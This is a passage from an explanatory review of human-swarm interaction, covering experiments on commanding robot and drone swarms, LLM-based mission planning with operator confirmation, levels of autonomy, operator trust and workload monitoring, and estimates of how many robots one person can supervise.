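Kolling and colleagues then compared selection with beacons in an experiment with 32 people, mostly students, who each used one of the two methods. The simulated robots had to find objects that appeared at random on a map and stay close to them to collect points before the objects lost their value. The robots also had to keep a chain of radio links to their base. After 25 minutes of training, each participant ran seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from open ground to a maze of rooms and clutter.

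With 100 robots, participants who selected robots scored 779 points on average, against 627 for those who placed beacons. The beacon group gave fewer instructions per mission, 39 against 56, but each one changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 in the selection group. Scores in the beacon group tended to be lower when instructions affected more robots. This may be because the beacons interrupted robots that were already doing something useful.

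The experiment also tested swarms of 50 to 200 robots on two of the maps. Robots in larger swarms had weaker sensors and radios, so that the swarms were about equally capable overall. Group commands are meant to keep the operator's effort constant as swarms grow, and participants did not give more instructions to larger swarms. However, each instruction moved more robots, and scores fell. Between 50 and 200 robots, the fitted trend drops by about 120 points for selection and 220 for beacons. Fully automatic swarms showed no such decline, so the likely cause is that the operators' control became less precise.

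Kolling and colleagues also ran the missions with no operator. On the open map, robots that wandered at random collected 64 percent of the points, compared with 49 percent under selection and 38 percent under beacons. Since the robots began each mission wandering at random, the participants would have scored higher by leaving them alone. Random wandering lost this advantage on the map of rooms and corridors, where it collected 29 percent and selection 35 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best automatic method collected 42 percent on that map.

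This is a hard test for human operators because the task never changed and the better automatic methods were designed for it. No participant had to tell the swarm that the mission had a new purpose, which is a large part of an operator's job. Even so, the result is a reason not to give orders merely to keep busy. In the flood search, an operator does more good by passing on that a care home has not answered its telephone than by tidying the drones' search pattern.

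### Steering through a helper robot

A leader can steer a group only if the others follow it. Some groups, such as birds over a runway, take no orders, but a person can still move them with something they avoid. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, borrowed this method from shepherds, who command a dog and let it move the sheep.

In November 2026 they reported an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen within 90 seconds. Under teleoperation, the participant steered the helper robot with a joystick. Under the shepherding method, the participant pressed a button for one of a few commands: circle the flock to the left or right, drive it forwards, or stop. The helper worked out its own path. For the drive command, it headed for the point

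$$P = C - (R + d)\,\hat{u}$$

where $C$ is the centre of the flock, $R$ the distance from the centre to the outermost agent, $d$ a safety gap, and $\hat{u}$ the direction from the flock to the pen. That puts the helper directly behind the flock and a little outside its edge, so the agents flee from it towards the pen. The software recalculated the point as the flock moved.

In a study by Yadav and colleagues, participants herded about 20 of the 25 agents into a pen when using commands and about 10 when using a joystick. They also rated the workload lower with commands, at 9.66 versus 11.87 on a 21-point scale. The team expected commands to have a greater advantage with a looser flock, which is harder to herd, but found no clear evidence that they did.

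Part of the improvement came from information built into the commands. The software had the positions of the pen and every agent, and the field had no obstacles. A drone over a real airfield would have none of these advantages. The formula also assumes a single flock, and the looser flocks sometimes split. One stray agent is enough to pull the calculated centre away from the rest, so the software ignored groups of fewer than three. This kept the helper with the main flock but did not bring the strays back.

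Despite the better results, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and one of them said they liked to have control over the helper at all times. Fourteen participants suggested combining the two methods, so that the helper would normally follow commands but a person could take over when the flock split or the helper circled too closely. Operators may reasonably accept a few extra seconds of steering in such cases, and a command system that doesn't allow it will frustrate them when they most need control.

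### Ordering a tactic in the CCAST system

An operator who selects robots and places beacons must still assemble a mission out of simple movements. A tactic is a named group behaviour, such as searching a building, that an operator can order without choosing each robot's moves. The American defence research agency DARPA built its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme around this idea. Its teams tested swarms in mock towns on army bases, with a final exercise in November 2021. In its slides, DARPA compares a mission to a game and tactics to the plays that a team has practised. The levels below tactics are the behaviours of individual robots and the algorithms that produce them.

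One of the two main teams, led by the company Raytheon BBN, developed a system called CCAST, which supported about 200 small drones and wheeled robots. According to Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots and for whatever they had found. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. An order to inspect the outside of a building went as follows:

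1. The operator pointed a hand controller at the building, opened a menu and chose the tactic "Surveil". The software entered the building as the target.
2. The operator could change the details, name particular robots or reject the order. For a routine inspection, the operator could also launch it at once with the default settings.
3. The dispatcher, a central program, picked robots that were nearby and had the right equipment. For this tactic it needed a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls, and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The model of drone did not matter.
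4. Each drone planned its own route, climbed above the rooftops, flew to the building and descended to inspect it, steering around trees and power lines. If its battery ran low, another drone could take its place.
5. A symbol on the model showed the progress of the tactic, and a panel at the operator's left listed every tactic in progress. The operator could end one by selecting it there. Otherwise the drones flew home when they had finished.

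The operator needed only a few hand movements for all of this, and would have needed the same number with three drones or thirty. But the operator gave up choosing which robots to use. A dispatcher that selects nearby drones first may take the ones an operator was planning to use on the next street, because it has no information about that plan.

CCAST let the operator address robots in three ways. The operator could use a call sign to command one vehicle, for instance to recall a drone that was flying oddly. A label, such as one for all the robots on the east side, sent the order to every robot with that label. A wildcard left the choice of robots to the dispatcher. Naming individual vehicles gave the operator the most control but took the longest, so it suited exceptions rather than routine work. Shane Clark of Raytheon BBN told Popular Science, in *An inside look at how one person can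 control a swarm*, that the operator of a 130-robot swarm was dealing with it "as a collective, not as individuals".

The drones needed a clear line of sight to a mobile-network base station, so they sometimes lost contact. When a tactic failed, the operator heard a synthetic voice say something like "Surveil failed". This was useful, but it did not indicate whether the drones had found the building blocked, lost their link or never set off.

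### Mission plans with signals

Most of a CCAST mission followed a plan that the team had written and tested in simulation beforehand. The plan was a tree of tactics. Some tactics started with the mission, some when an earlier tactic finished, and others on a signal. The operator's model showed a signal as a red button under a raised cover, and pressing it started every tactic tied to that signal.

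A typical plan had three phases. In the first, drones inspected the buildings to gather information. The second used that information to locate a particular target, and the third secured it. The operator decided when conditions were right for each phase. Signals also divided the work within a phase. The first inspections had a separate signal for each part of the town, which lowered the risk of drones colliding on their way to and from the launch area.

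In a flood search, the same kind of signal could keep the boats' supply drones on the ground until the operator had seen the first map of the current. Signals let people do most of their thinking beforehand and still make a real decision on the day. However, one tactic can trigger others when it finishes, so a single button press may approve a long chain of actions. CCAST partly addressed this by highlighting the robots and areas involved when the operator pointed at an item in the plan. An operator should look at the whole chain before pressing the button, and a planning team should add a new signal wherever the next step has different moral weight.

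The two operators studied by Adams and colleagues completed their missions, though they were estimated to be overloaded at times. Both had helped to develop the system. A firefighter with a week's training might take longer to use the menus and find the dispatcher's choices more surprising.

*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes how an operator on another OFFSET team gave the same kinds of order by drawing symbols for tactics on a map with a pen or mouse. A line between two symbols made one tactic follow the other, and a loop drawn around some of the robots restricted the order to them. The robots then bid for the tasks, and the best-suited ones took them.

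At an exercise in 2020 with up to 80 robots, the operators found the drawing intuitive, but radio problems meant they could give tasks to only a few robots at a time. Reports arrived late, and robots went offline as the operators tried to use them. Williamson and colleagues concluded that the interface could not overcome these problems. By the exercise in November 2021, the team had fixed the radios, and it normally launched 60 robots, and close to a hundred in stress tests.

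### Turning ordinary instructions into plans

A library of tactics works well if the operator knows what is in it and one of the tactics suits the situation. A language model can accept an instruction such as "send two drones to the collapsed building with the red roof and keep another up high as a radio relay". It has to work out which building that is, break the request into tasks, match them to the available drones and put the steps in order. It may make a sensible-sounding mistake at any of these steps, such as sending a drone in low before another has mapped the power lines.

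Early attempts relied heavily on people to catch such mistakes. *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) presented a proof of concept in which a language model wrote the program that each robot would run. The software first checked that the program would run. The user then watched the simulated swarm and told the model how the swarm's behaviour differed from what they wanted. Finally, the model looked for security flaws. Strobel and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge a video of the simulation without human help. It concluded that the robots were flocking successfully, although they were moving at random. Video analysis has improved since 2024, but checks by a model still need testing on cases where the swarm has failed.

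Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, describe LLM-CRF, a system in which drones fly only after the operator confirms the plan. The operator speaks or marks an image, and a language model turns the request into a form with fields for the task, target, priority and constraints. The model then writes a plan as program code, using worked examples and a store of facts about the drones and standard search methods. The operator sees a short summary and can open the reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan and says why, the model writes another.

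Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, tested four methods of controlling three drones. Each operator used every method at ten simulated disaster sites, for a total of 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, one searched for survivors with a thermal camera and one relayed the radio signal. A mission failed if any drone hit an obstacle, broke the radio chain or entered a zone of dangerous wind.

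| Method | Successful missions | Area searched | Survivors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators wrote and debugged the code by hand | 87% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without the facts and examples | 11% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 393 s |
| LLM-CRF without operator confirmation | 62% | 92.3% | 79.8% | 387 s |
| Full LLM-CRF | 94% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 463 s |

The full system searched 96.2 percent of the area, only slightly more than operators did by writing Python code themselves, but it cut the time by almost two-thirds. Writing Python, however, is not a realistic example of how a rescue team would otherwise command drones. A menu of tactics like CCAST's would have been a fairer comparison, and the experiment gives no evidence that a language model beats one. The unaided model's 11 percent is also weak evidence of how current systems would perform, because the model,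 Qwen-14B-Chat, dates from 2023.

Without operator confirmation, 38 percent of the missions failed, compared with 6 percent with it. In half of the failures without confirmation, a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared after the mission began, and a badly placed relay drone caused most of the others. An operator who had seen a weather alert could, for example, tell the model to avoid the north-west. The model replanned successfully in 97 percent of the cases that operators flagged. Involving the operator added 76 seconds per mission on average. Ji and colleagues state that confirmation completely removes the risk of errors from the language model, which is too strong, since some confirmed missions still failed.

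Their workload figures are less reliable. The results table gives a workload score of 28.3 out of 100 with confirmation and 42.8 without it, but the text reverses these scores and describes confirmation as a small added burden. The experiment also used three drones, few enough for an operator to read the whole plan, so it cannot show whether the same person could check a plan for fifty.

### Checking plans against formal rules

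Some errors do not need a person to spot them. If casualties must come before burning sheds, a program can enforce that order, provided someone has written it in a form with only one meaning. Temporal logic is such a form. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, including $\Box$ for "at every moment" and $\Diamond$ for "now or at some later moment". Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, write a mission as

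$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{norm}} \wedge \bigwedge_{e} \Box\,(\text{seen}_e \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{handled}_e)$$

The first part, $\varphi_{\text{norm}}$, is the planned work, such as visiting each part of a site. The second part covers every type of event $e$ that might come up and requires that whenever the robots see one, they eventually deal with it.

Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a map of the stages a mission can be in and the tasks that lead from one stage to another. If the rule is "rescue the injured, then put out the large fires", the only way out of the first stage is a rescue. The planner builds only sequences of tasks that lead from the start of the map to an approved end, so the language model cannot put firefighting before the rescue. The model breaks each task into steps, using a library of earlier plans, and another program assigns the steps to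 robots. During the mission, the system tracks the current stage. If no path leads from that stage to an approved end, the mission can no longer satisfy the rules.

The guarantee does not cover timing, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A swarm that reaches an injured worker an hour late still satisfies the formula. Speed comes from the planner, which gives priority to schedules that finish sooner. The guarantee also does not cover whether the camera was right to label a shape as a person, or whether the rule expresses what the mission commander meant. The software will enforce a mistaken rule exactly as written.

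Chen and colleagues tested the system on a simulated chemical plant with 40 robots: helicopters, smaller drones, and legged, tracked and wheeled machines. In one eleven-minute mission with a single operator, the robots handled 41 tasks, including fires, leaks and casualties. The system had divided these tasks into 155 steps, and it changed its plans as the robots learned more. For one gas fire, the best method needed a metal mesh, but a drone searched for two minutes without finding one. The system switched to water, and the drone found a source 35 seconds later.

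In a harder comparison, the system completed 96 percent of its tasks, while the best of seven rival systems completed 76 percent. Its one planning failure came while the language model was working out the steps of a task. Rivals that used a language model to write every robot's actions directly failed far more often, mainly because they produced unworkable steps or gave steps to unsuitable robots. Without human checking, the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and without the library of earlier plans it fell to 47.3.

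Eighteen volunteers, three with relevant expertise, also tried the system. It cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. The experts stepped in more often and ended up with better plans, which suggests that confirmation is most useful when the person knows enough to disagree. Chen and colleagues also report a lower workload, but give the reduction as 11.5 percent in one place and 49 percent in another.

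In a trial with real robots on a 16 by 14 metre model plant, two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged ones completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. One legged robot sealed a leaking tank with its foot. Three operators supervised the robots and each intervened 16 times on average, so the trial is weak evidence of whether one person could command a swarm. It also depended on continuous communication, which a disaster may well cut off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that steps such as "fetch water" require physical skills that today's robots often lack.

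The system is meant to limit the operator to occasional, high-level confirmation. But in the eleven-minute simulation the operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds, most of them to identify or verify what the robots had seen. Few people could give each of those much thought. Because of the formal rules, the operator didn't have to check the order of the tasks, but someone still had to decide which of the remaining confirmations needed a human.

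## Choosing how much the swarm may do alone

A team can reduce confirmations like those in the chemical plant by raising the level of autonomy, which is how much the swarm may decide and do without an operator's approval. The team must also decide whether the operator or the software may change that level during flight, or whether it stays fixed.

### One swarm at several levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a ten-point scale of automation. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. A single number is too crude for a swarm that flies well but mistakes rocks for people. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The table applies this method to two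 jobs in a flood search.

| Function | Navigation | Identifying people |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The drone measures its position and its distance from obstacles | The drone films the ground |
| Analysis | Software works out which obstacles are in the way | Software marks shapes that may be people and scores each one |
| Decision | Software picks a new route | The operator looks at the image and decides whether it shows a person |
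| Action | The drone turns | The drone keeps the shape in view, and the mission commander sends a boat |

This swarm navigates entirely by itself, but a person decides about each possible casualty. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulated search. Software divides the area among the drones, which sweep it in parallel strips. The operator has to confirm every suspected person, because the detector raised false alarms and missed victims in early tests.

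The operator also sets two confidence thresholds. If the detector's score passes the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If the score passes only the lower one, the drone sends a temporary alert and scans the object more closely. The drone then dismisses the object and flies on unless the closer scan raises the score above the higher threshold.

A person therefore has to approve every find, but a drone can dismiss a possible sighting without approval. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the operator gets no alert about a man under a tarpaulin who scores 0.35. If a woman half hidden by a branch scores 0.6, the drone may leave her behind if the operator is too busy to look in time. This kind of supervision is better at catching false alarms than missed people, and a team that wants to miss fewer people has to lower the thresholds and accept more alerts.

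Drones can safely take some actions before a person decides. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes a river rescue in which a drone that detects a likely victim immediately starts following them and asks for confirmation. If the drone has mistaken a floating log for a person, following it for half a minute does little harm. The boat sets out only after people have confirmed the sighting.

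### Four ways to set the level

| Who sets the level | What triggers a change | Main benefit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team, before launch | Nothing, or a planned stage of the mission | People can test and learn what the swarm will do | Conditions change but the level does not, and people lose skills they never use |
| The operator, during the mission | The operator's own judgement | The level can reflect information that the swarm lacks | Mode confusion, when the operator is wrong about which mode the swarm is in |
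| The system | A measurement of the swarm's results, its sensors or the operator | The level can change when the operator has no time to change it | Work changes hands unexpectedly, often at a bad moment |
| Operator and system together | A proposal that the other side can refuse or modify | The choice draws on both sources of information | Overreliance, when the operator accepts whatever the system proposes |

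A team that fixes the swarm's level of autonomy beforehand can still set different levels for different stages of a mission. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click, but takes manual control only in the final minutes.

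A person therefore chooses the destination and handles the arrival, when the drop point may no longer look as it did on the map, and the drones fly themselves in between. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it does not give the number of deliveries or of drones per operator, and other things may have changed in that month. The group is barely a swarm, because a central planner sets its routes, but a true swarm could divide the work between person and drones in the same way. Arrivals need to be far enough apart for the operator to keep up. If each final approach takes three minutes and a drone arrives every two, the operator falls another minute behind with each arrival.

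Letting the operator change the level of autonomy gives more flexibility but can cause mode confusion. Suppose an operator steers the swarm towards a church, then answers a radio call while a colleague switches the search back to automatic. When the drones turn away, the operator thinks they are still under manual control and starts looking for a fault. A prominent display of the current mode helps. An operator may also be too busy to change the level when a change would help most, such as when forty alerts are unanswered.

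The system can instead change its own level of autonomy. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* that rescue drones should lower their own autonomy when their vision becomes unreliable. In their example, a drone flying over snow detects a possible victim with a confidence of 0.43. Before the drone follows the person without permission, its software makes two checks. It runs the detector several times with random parts switched off, and treats wide disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. It also compares the scene with the detector's training images, since a detector trained in clear weather can be wrong in fog and still report high confidence. If the detector looks unreliable, the drone asks the operator.

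Abraham and colleagues did not test the proposal. It would work poorly when snow affects every drone and they all request help at once. The plan in that case is to rank the requests and let the drones still waiting for the operator act on their own best guess. Some drones would then be acting alone in conditions that were supposed to call for a person's decision.

In a negotiated arrangement, the software may recommend an action and leave the choice to the operator. Barr and colleagues built an advising agent that estimates the long-term benefit of each possible action, such as flying lower over a wood, and suggests the best few. They had recordings of only a few human operators, so they generated many slightly altered versions of those recordings to train the agent. Teams performed significantly better with the advice. In a preliminary version, the advice had its own tab, and operators who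 felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts often missed it. The final version puts alerts and advice in one list, in different colours.

### Comparing supervised and autonomous swarms

*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) compares a supervised swarm with a fully autonomous one in a simulator called HARIS. By default, five drones share out twelve places that may contain casualties. The autonomous swarm flies to each place to check. In the supervised version, a person watches camera images that sharpen as a drone approaches, and can classify the place early to save the rest of the journey. The score is the number of classifications per minute multiplied by the share that are correct.

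Hunt and colleagues expected the supervised swarm to outperform the autonomous one, which they ran as a benchmark, but they published no scores for either. HARIS is therefore a way to test whether supervision helps, but the paper, despite its title, is not evidence that it does. The scoring rule can also favour speed over accuracy. An autonomous swarm that classifies all twelve places correctly in six minutes scores 2, while a hasty operator who gets nine right in four minutes scores 2.25, even if all three mistakes are casualties left without help.

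In a 2018 experiment described in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues asked 20 people with no experience of swarms to search for 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. The robots always flocked and avoided obstacles by themselves. Under manual control, the participant chose the flock's direction. Under full autonomy, a search algorithm chose it and the participant could only watch. Under mixed control, either the participant or the algorithm could choose it. Each participant ran three five-minute trials at each level of autonomy.

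| Level | Average targets found | Average trust during the trial (−10 to +10) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.3 | 5.1 |
| Mixed | 66.4 | 4.0 |
| Fully autonomous | 55.6 | 2.6 |

Participants had a much lower workload under full autonomy than at the other two levels, but the swarm found a quarter fewer targets than under manual control. The mixed version shows how negotiation can go wrong. A warning appeared when the robots had found three or fewer targets in the last 15 seconds. If that went on for ten seconds, the system recommended changing who was in charge, counted down from ten and then made the change itself, though the participant could reverse it.

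According to Nam and colleagues, participants followed 99 percent of the recommendations. That figure may include people who let the countdown run out, because the system made five switches on average and the participants about six and a half. Either way, people rarely resisted. The automatic search ran for 38 percent of the time, and since it was the less effective search method, following the system probably led participants to find fewer targets. The rule measured whether the current search was going badly, but not whether the alternative would be better.

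The result depends on how good the person is as well as on the algorithm. Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, gave 16 people a more stressful job. Each participant ran through a virtual city collecting treasure while pursuers chased them, and three drones marked nearby people on a small map. In one version the participant and the software shared control by adding together two maps of where the drones should look:

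$$\phi_s = w_u\phi_u + w_a\phi_a$$

Here $\phi_u$ is the area the participant shaded on a tablet, and $\phi_a$ is the software's own map, which gives higher values to the participant's blind spots and to places where it has detected people. The weights $w_u$ and $w_a$ are equal. The drones spend more time where the combined map has higher values. No one has to switch modes, and the drones keep working usefully when the participant is too busy running to give orders.

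The eight experienced video-game players scored slightly better with shared control, while the eight novices did best when the drones ran themselves. Both findings are weak, because the differences among the experienced players fell just short of statistical significance, and among the novices only the gap between full autonomy and drawing a separate route for each drone was significant. The evidence is clearer that shared control needed fewer commands than either method in which the drones relied on the participant alone. Nearly everyone preferred shading an area to the other ways of giving commands, so the preference for having some control was stronger than the gain in score.

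### Whether more autonomy means less control

Giving a swarm more autonomy does not necessarily reduce human control, because a person who spends the whole mission choosing each robot's movements may have little control over the outcome. In a simulated rescue at sea with 20 drones, *To Swarm or Not to Swarm* compared setting each drone's route with assigning areas to the swarm as a whole. Operators who assigned areas had a lower workload and a better awareness of the situation, and they found more objects with far fewer inputs. A hybrid interface that offered both methods did less well overall than area control alone.

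Automating the analysis can also help a person decide. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, gave operators in the HARIS simulator a forecast of how many drones they would need to finish a task on time. They tested 180 participants and found that the forecasts improved the team's performance without significantly adding to the workload. The operators still decided how many drones to send, but they no longer had to guess how many the task required.

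Human steering helps a swarm only up to a point, which depends on the surroundings. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) found that a simulated swarm needed some human influence where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but that beyond a certain point more influence worsened its performance. Kolling and colleagues had similar results in their comparison of open ground with rooms and corridors.

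Automation does reduce control when it takes over a job and then hands it back to someone who is not ready. Abraham and colleagues give the 2018 Uber crash as an example. The test car did the sensing, the analysis and most of the driving. Its system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact, and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed with 1.3 seconds left. Uber had not enabled automatic emergency braking in those circumstances or designed the system to alert the driver, so the driver was left to brake without warning.

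Too little work can also leave an operator unprepared. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) cites findings that people perform worse when their workload is very low, as they do when it is very high. Operators' skills also fade. Longo uses the term "moral deskilling" for cases where a system regularly takes difficult decisions away from people, who then lose the practice that good judgement requires but remain responsible for the result.

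A team can often tell the two situations apart by looking at what the operator still practises. If the swarm plans its routes and the operator spends the morning checking images of possible casualties, the operator will be ready for a doubtful image in the afternoon. If the software accepts or dismisses all the easy images and passes on one hard case an hour, the operator judges that case without recent practice and with little idea of what the detector usually gets wrong. In the second situation, the operator needs a regular share of ordinary images or frequent drills, even though the software could handle those images faster. The operator also needs enough warning to look at the scene before deciding.

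### Trust as a reason to change the level

Some researchers want the system to raise or lower the swarm's autonomy according to how much the operator trusts it. People generally trust a swarm less when they see it go wrong. In simulated emergencies in *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), people rated their trust in a drone swarm at about 2 out of 5 when some drones misbehaved, and at about 4 after a repair method corrected them.

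But trust may depend on something other than reliability. Participants in the 2018 search experiment trusted the fully autonomous swarm least, and Nam and colleagues suggest that they disliked having no control over it. The fully autonomous swarm also found fewer targets, which could explain the result equally well. In the mixed version, trust hardly changed with who was in charge, which better supports their explanation. Being able to take over seems to have mattered more than actually steering.

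Nam and colleagues also argue that people who only watched were more aware of how the swarm was doing, because their trust rose and fell with its results. But the correlation was only 0.14, so the swarm's results accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust. Under manual control, trust and results were practically unrelated. Trust would therefore be a very poor measure of how well the swarm was working.

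People also differ in how they react to the same events. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to supervise a simulated formation searching for 30 survivors. Participants could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to confirm survivors better, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust. About 59 percent reacted fairly evenly to good and bad performance. Another 33 percent tended to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, and 8 percent did the opposite. If the swarm's autonomy depended on the operator's trust, a brief period of poor performance could restrict it for much longer under some operators than under others.

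In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) predicted operators' trust with errors up to 40 percent smaller than an earlier model's under manual control and up to 29 percent smaller under full autonomy. Designers still have to decide how the system should respond to these predictions. An operator who trusts a faulty swarm needs a warning, and giving that swarm more autonomy would make matters worse. Williams and colleagues plan a system that guides the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. Honestly showing the detector's record in similar conditions would do this more respectfully than adjusting the swarm's behaviour to manage the operator's feelings.

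### Reading the operator's brain and body

Asking people about their workload or trust interrupts them, so researchers have looked for signals that they can record continuously. One index from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, compares fast beta waves with slower alpha and theta waves:

$$E \propto \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

A higher value suggests the person is more engaged. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes an experiment that used EEG to switch a task between manual and automatic control. The adaptive group performed better than the control groups, reported a lower workload, and did better at a second task of listening for unusual sounds. The experiment did not involve a swarm, but it is evidence that a brain signal can be used to choose useful moments to switch.

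Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the scalp and estimates how much oxygen-rich blood is in the brain tissue beneath. In *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024) tried it on one participant, who was also one of the researchers. The participant first assigned individual drones to individual tasks, then used a heat map to assign clusters of drones to clusters of tasks. The sensors picked up a trend towards greater activity in a part of the left frontal brain that people use for working memory and decisions.

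The trial showed that a person can wear the equipment while directing a simulated swarm, but it did not establish which interface was more demanding. Abioye and colleagues say the result does not generalise. They proposed a display that would adapt to the measured workload, but left it for later work. They also expect problems outside the laboratory, because movement and changing light disturb the readings and each new user needs lengthy calibration. Hirshfield, Wickens and colleagues (2023) reviewed the wider research on this technique and concluded that only a few studies were suitable for judging how well it works in complex real-world tasks. Those few showed that it can detect changes in workload.

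The University of Southampton's *FAST-PI* project set out to use another brain signal, the error-related potential, which appears when a person perceives something going wrong. The system would use this signal to estimate operators' trust as they identify casualties with a drone swarm. High trust would give the swarm more autonomy, and low trust would let the operator step in and fly drones by hand. The project's description gives aims but no results. One difficulty is that the signal depends on the operator noticing the error. If a drone passes over a casualty and nobody notices, the estimate of trust stays high.

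In a more recent trial, Chen and colleagues recorded heart rate and the skin's electrical response while 18 volunteers directed a swarm through a language model. The readings stayed fairly steady when the swarm could carry out a task at once, but stress rose when a plan failed and the volunteer had to go back to the language model. The researchers did not use these signals to change the swarm's autonomy.

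The study's result still points to a risk in adjusting the swarm's autonomy to the operator's stress. A system that treats stress as overload and gives the swarm more to do alone may take work away from the operator just after the swarm's own plan has failed. An operator whose heart is racing may be overloaded, or may be the only one who has understood the problem. The system would need to identify the cause of the stress before it could choose the right response.

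### Objections to monitoring, and safeguards

Longo raises several objections that better sensors would not resolve. Function creep is as much a risk here as with detailed logs, and a junior operator may not feel free to refuse the headset when a commander asks. The system also measures the operator in detail, but the operator may not be able to find out why the swarm has just taken over a task or which reading triggered the change. That makes mode confusion more likely and leaves the operator with no basis for objecting.

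People also differ in what is normal for them. A model trained mostly on neurotypical people may misclassify an autistic operator, or one with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), as distracted or distressed when they are working well. The system might then take decisions away from a capable operator, and the organisation might use the same result to question their fitness for the job. Calibrating the model to each operator could reduce such errors, but it requires collecting even more personal data.

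Longo proposes a display that shows operators when and why the level of autonomy changes and lets them easily contest or reverse the change. Longo also proposes clear rules on consent, privacy and the use of the data, and argues that these measures are needed together because even a perfectly clear display would not stop a manager from reusing the recordings. For consent to mean much, an operator who declines monitoring should be able to do the same job without it.

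In many missions the team can avoid the problem by measuring the backlog of tasks instead of the operator's physical state. Twelve unanswered alerts, the oldest four minutes old, are good evidence that an operator has too much to do, whatever their pulse. The system could then offer to take over route changes for ten minutes and show the queue as its reason. The operator can check the queue at a glance and refuse the offer.

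## Setting how many robots one person supervises

A queue of unanswered alerts can also mean that the operator has too many robots. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. In 2004, *Fan-out* by Olsen and Wood proposed an equation for it. The equation is easy to use but usually overestimates the number, and it suits robots that work separately better than it suits a swarm.

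### The basic estimate

Suppose a drone can search acceptably for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's help. The 60 seconds is its neglect time ($NT$) and the 10 seconds its interaction time ($IT$). While the first drone searches alone, the operator can help six others, one after another, before the first needs help again. The operator can therefore supervise seven drones:

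$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{60}{10} + 1 = 7$$

With seven drones the operator has no free time, because seven interactions fill each 70-second round. The estimate assumes that the drones need help in turn and that the operator always knows which one is next. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and it may search badly or hover uselessly in the meantime.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore argue that predictions have to include waiting time ($WT$). A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because several are already in the queue, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and not noticed the problem. If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds for attention, the estimate falls from seven to four:

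$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1 = \frac{60}{10 + 10} + 1 = 4$$

This version counts waiting as operator time. That is reasonable if the operator spends those ten seconds working out which drone is in trouble and why. If the drone is only waiting for the operator to finish with another drone, the formula counts the same seconds twice and the estimate is too cautious.

Waiting can have a larger effect than in this example. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell simulated identical, independent drones and found that including waiting time cut the predicted number one operator could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from lost situation awareness. The number fell by 36 percent even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions. Such automation shortens the queue, but the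 operator still needs time to understand each problem.

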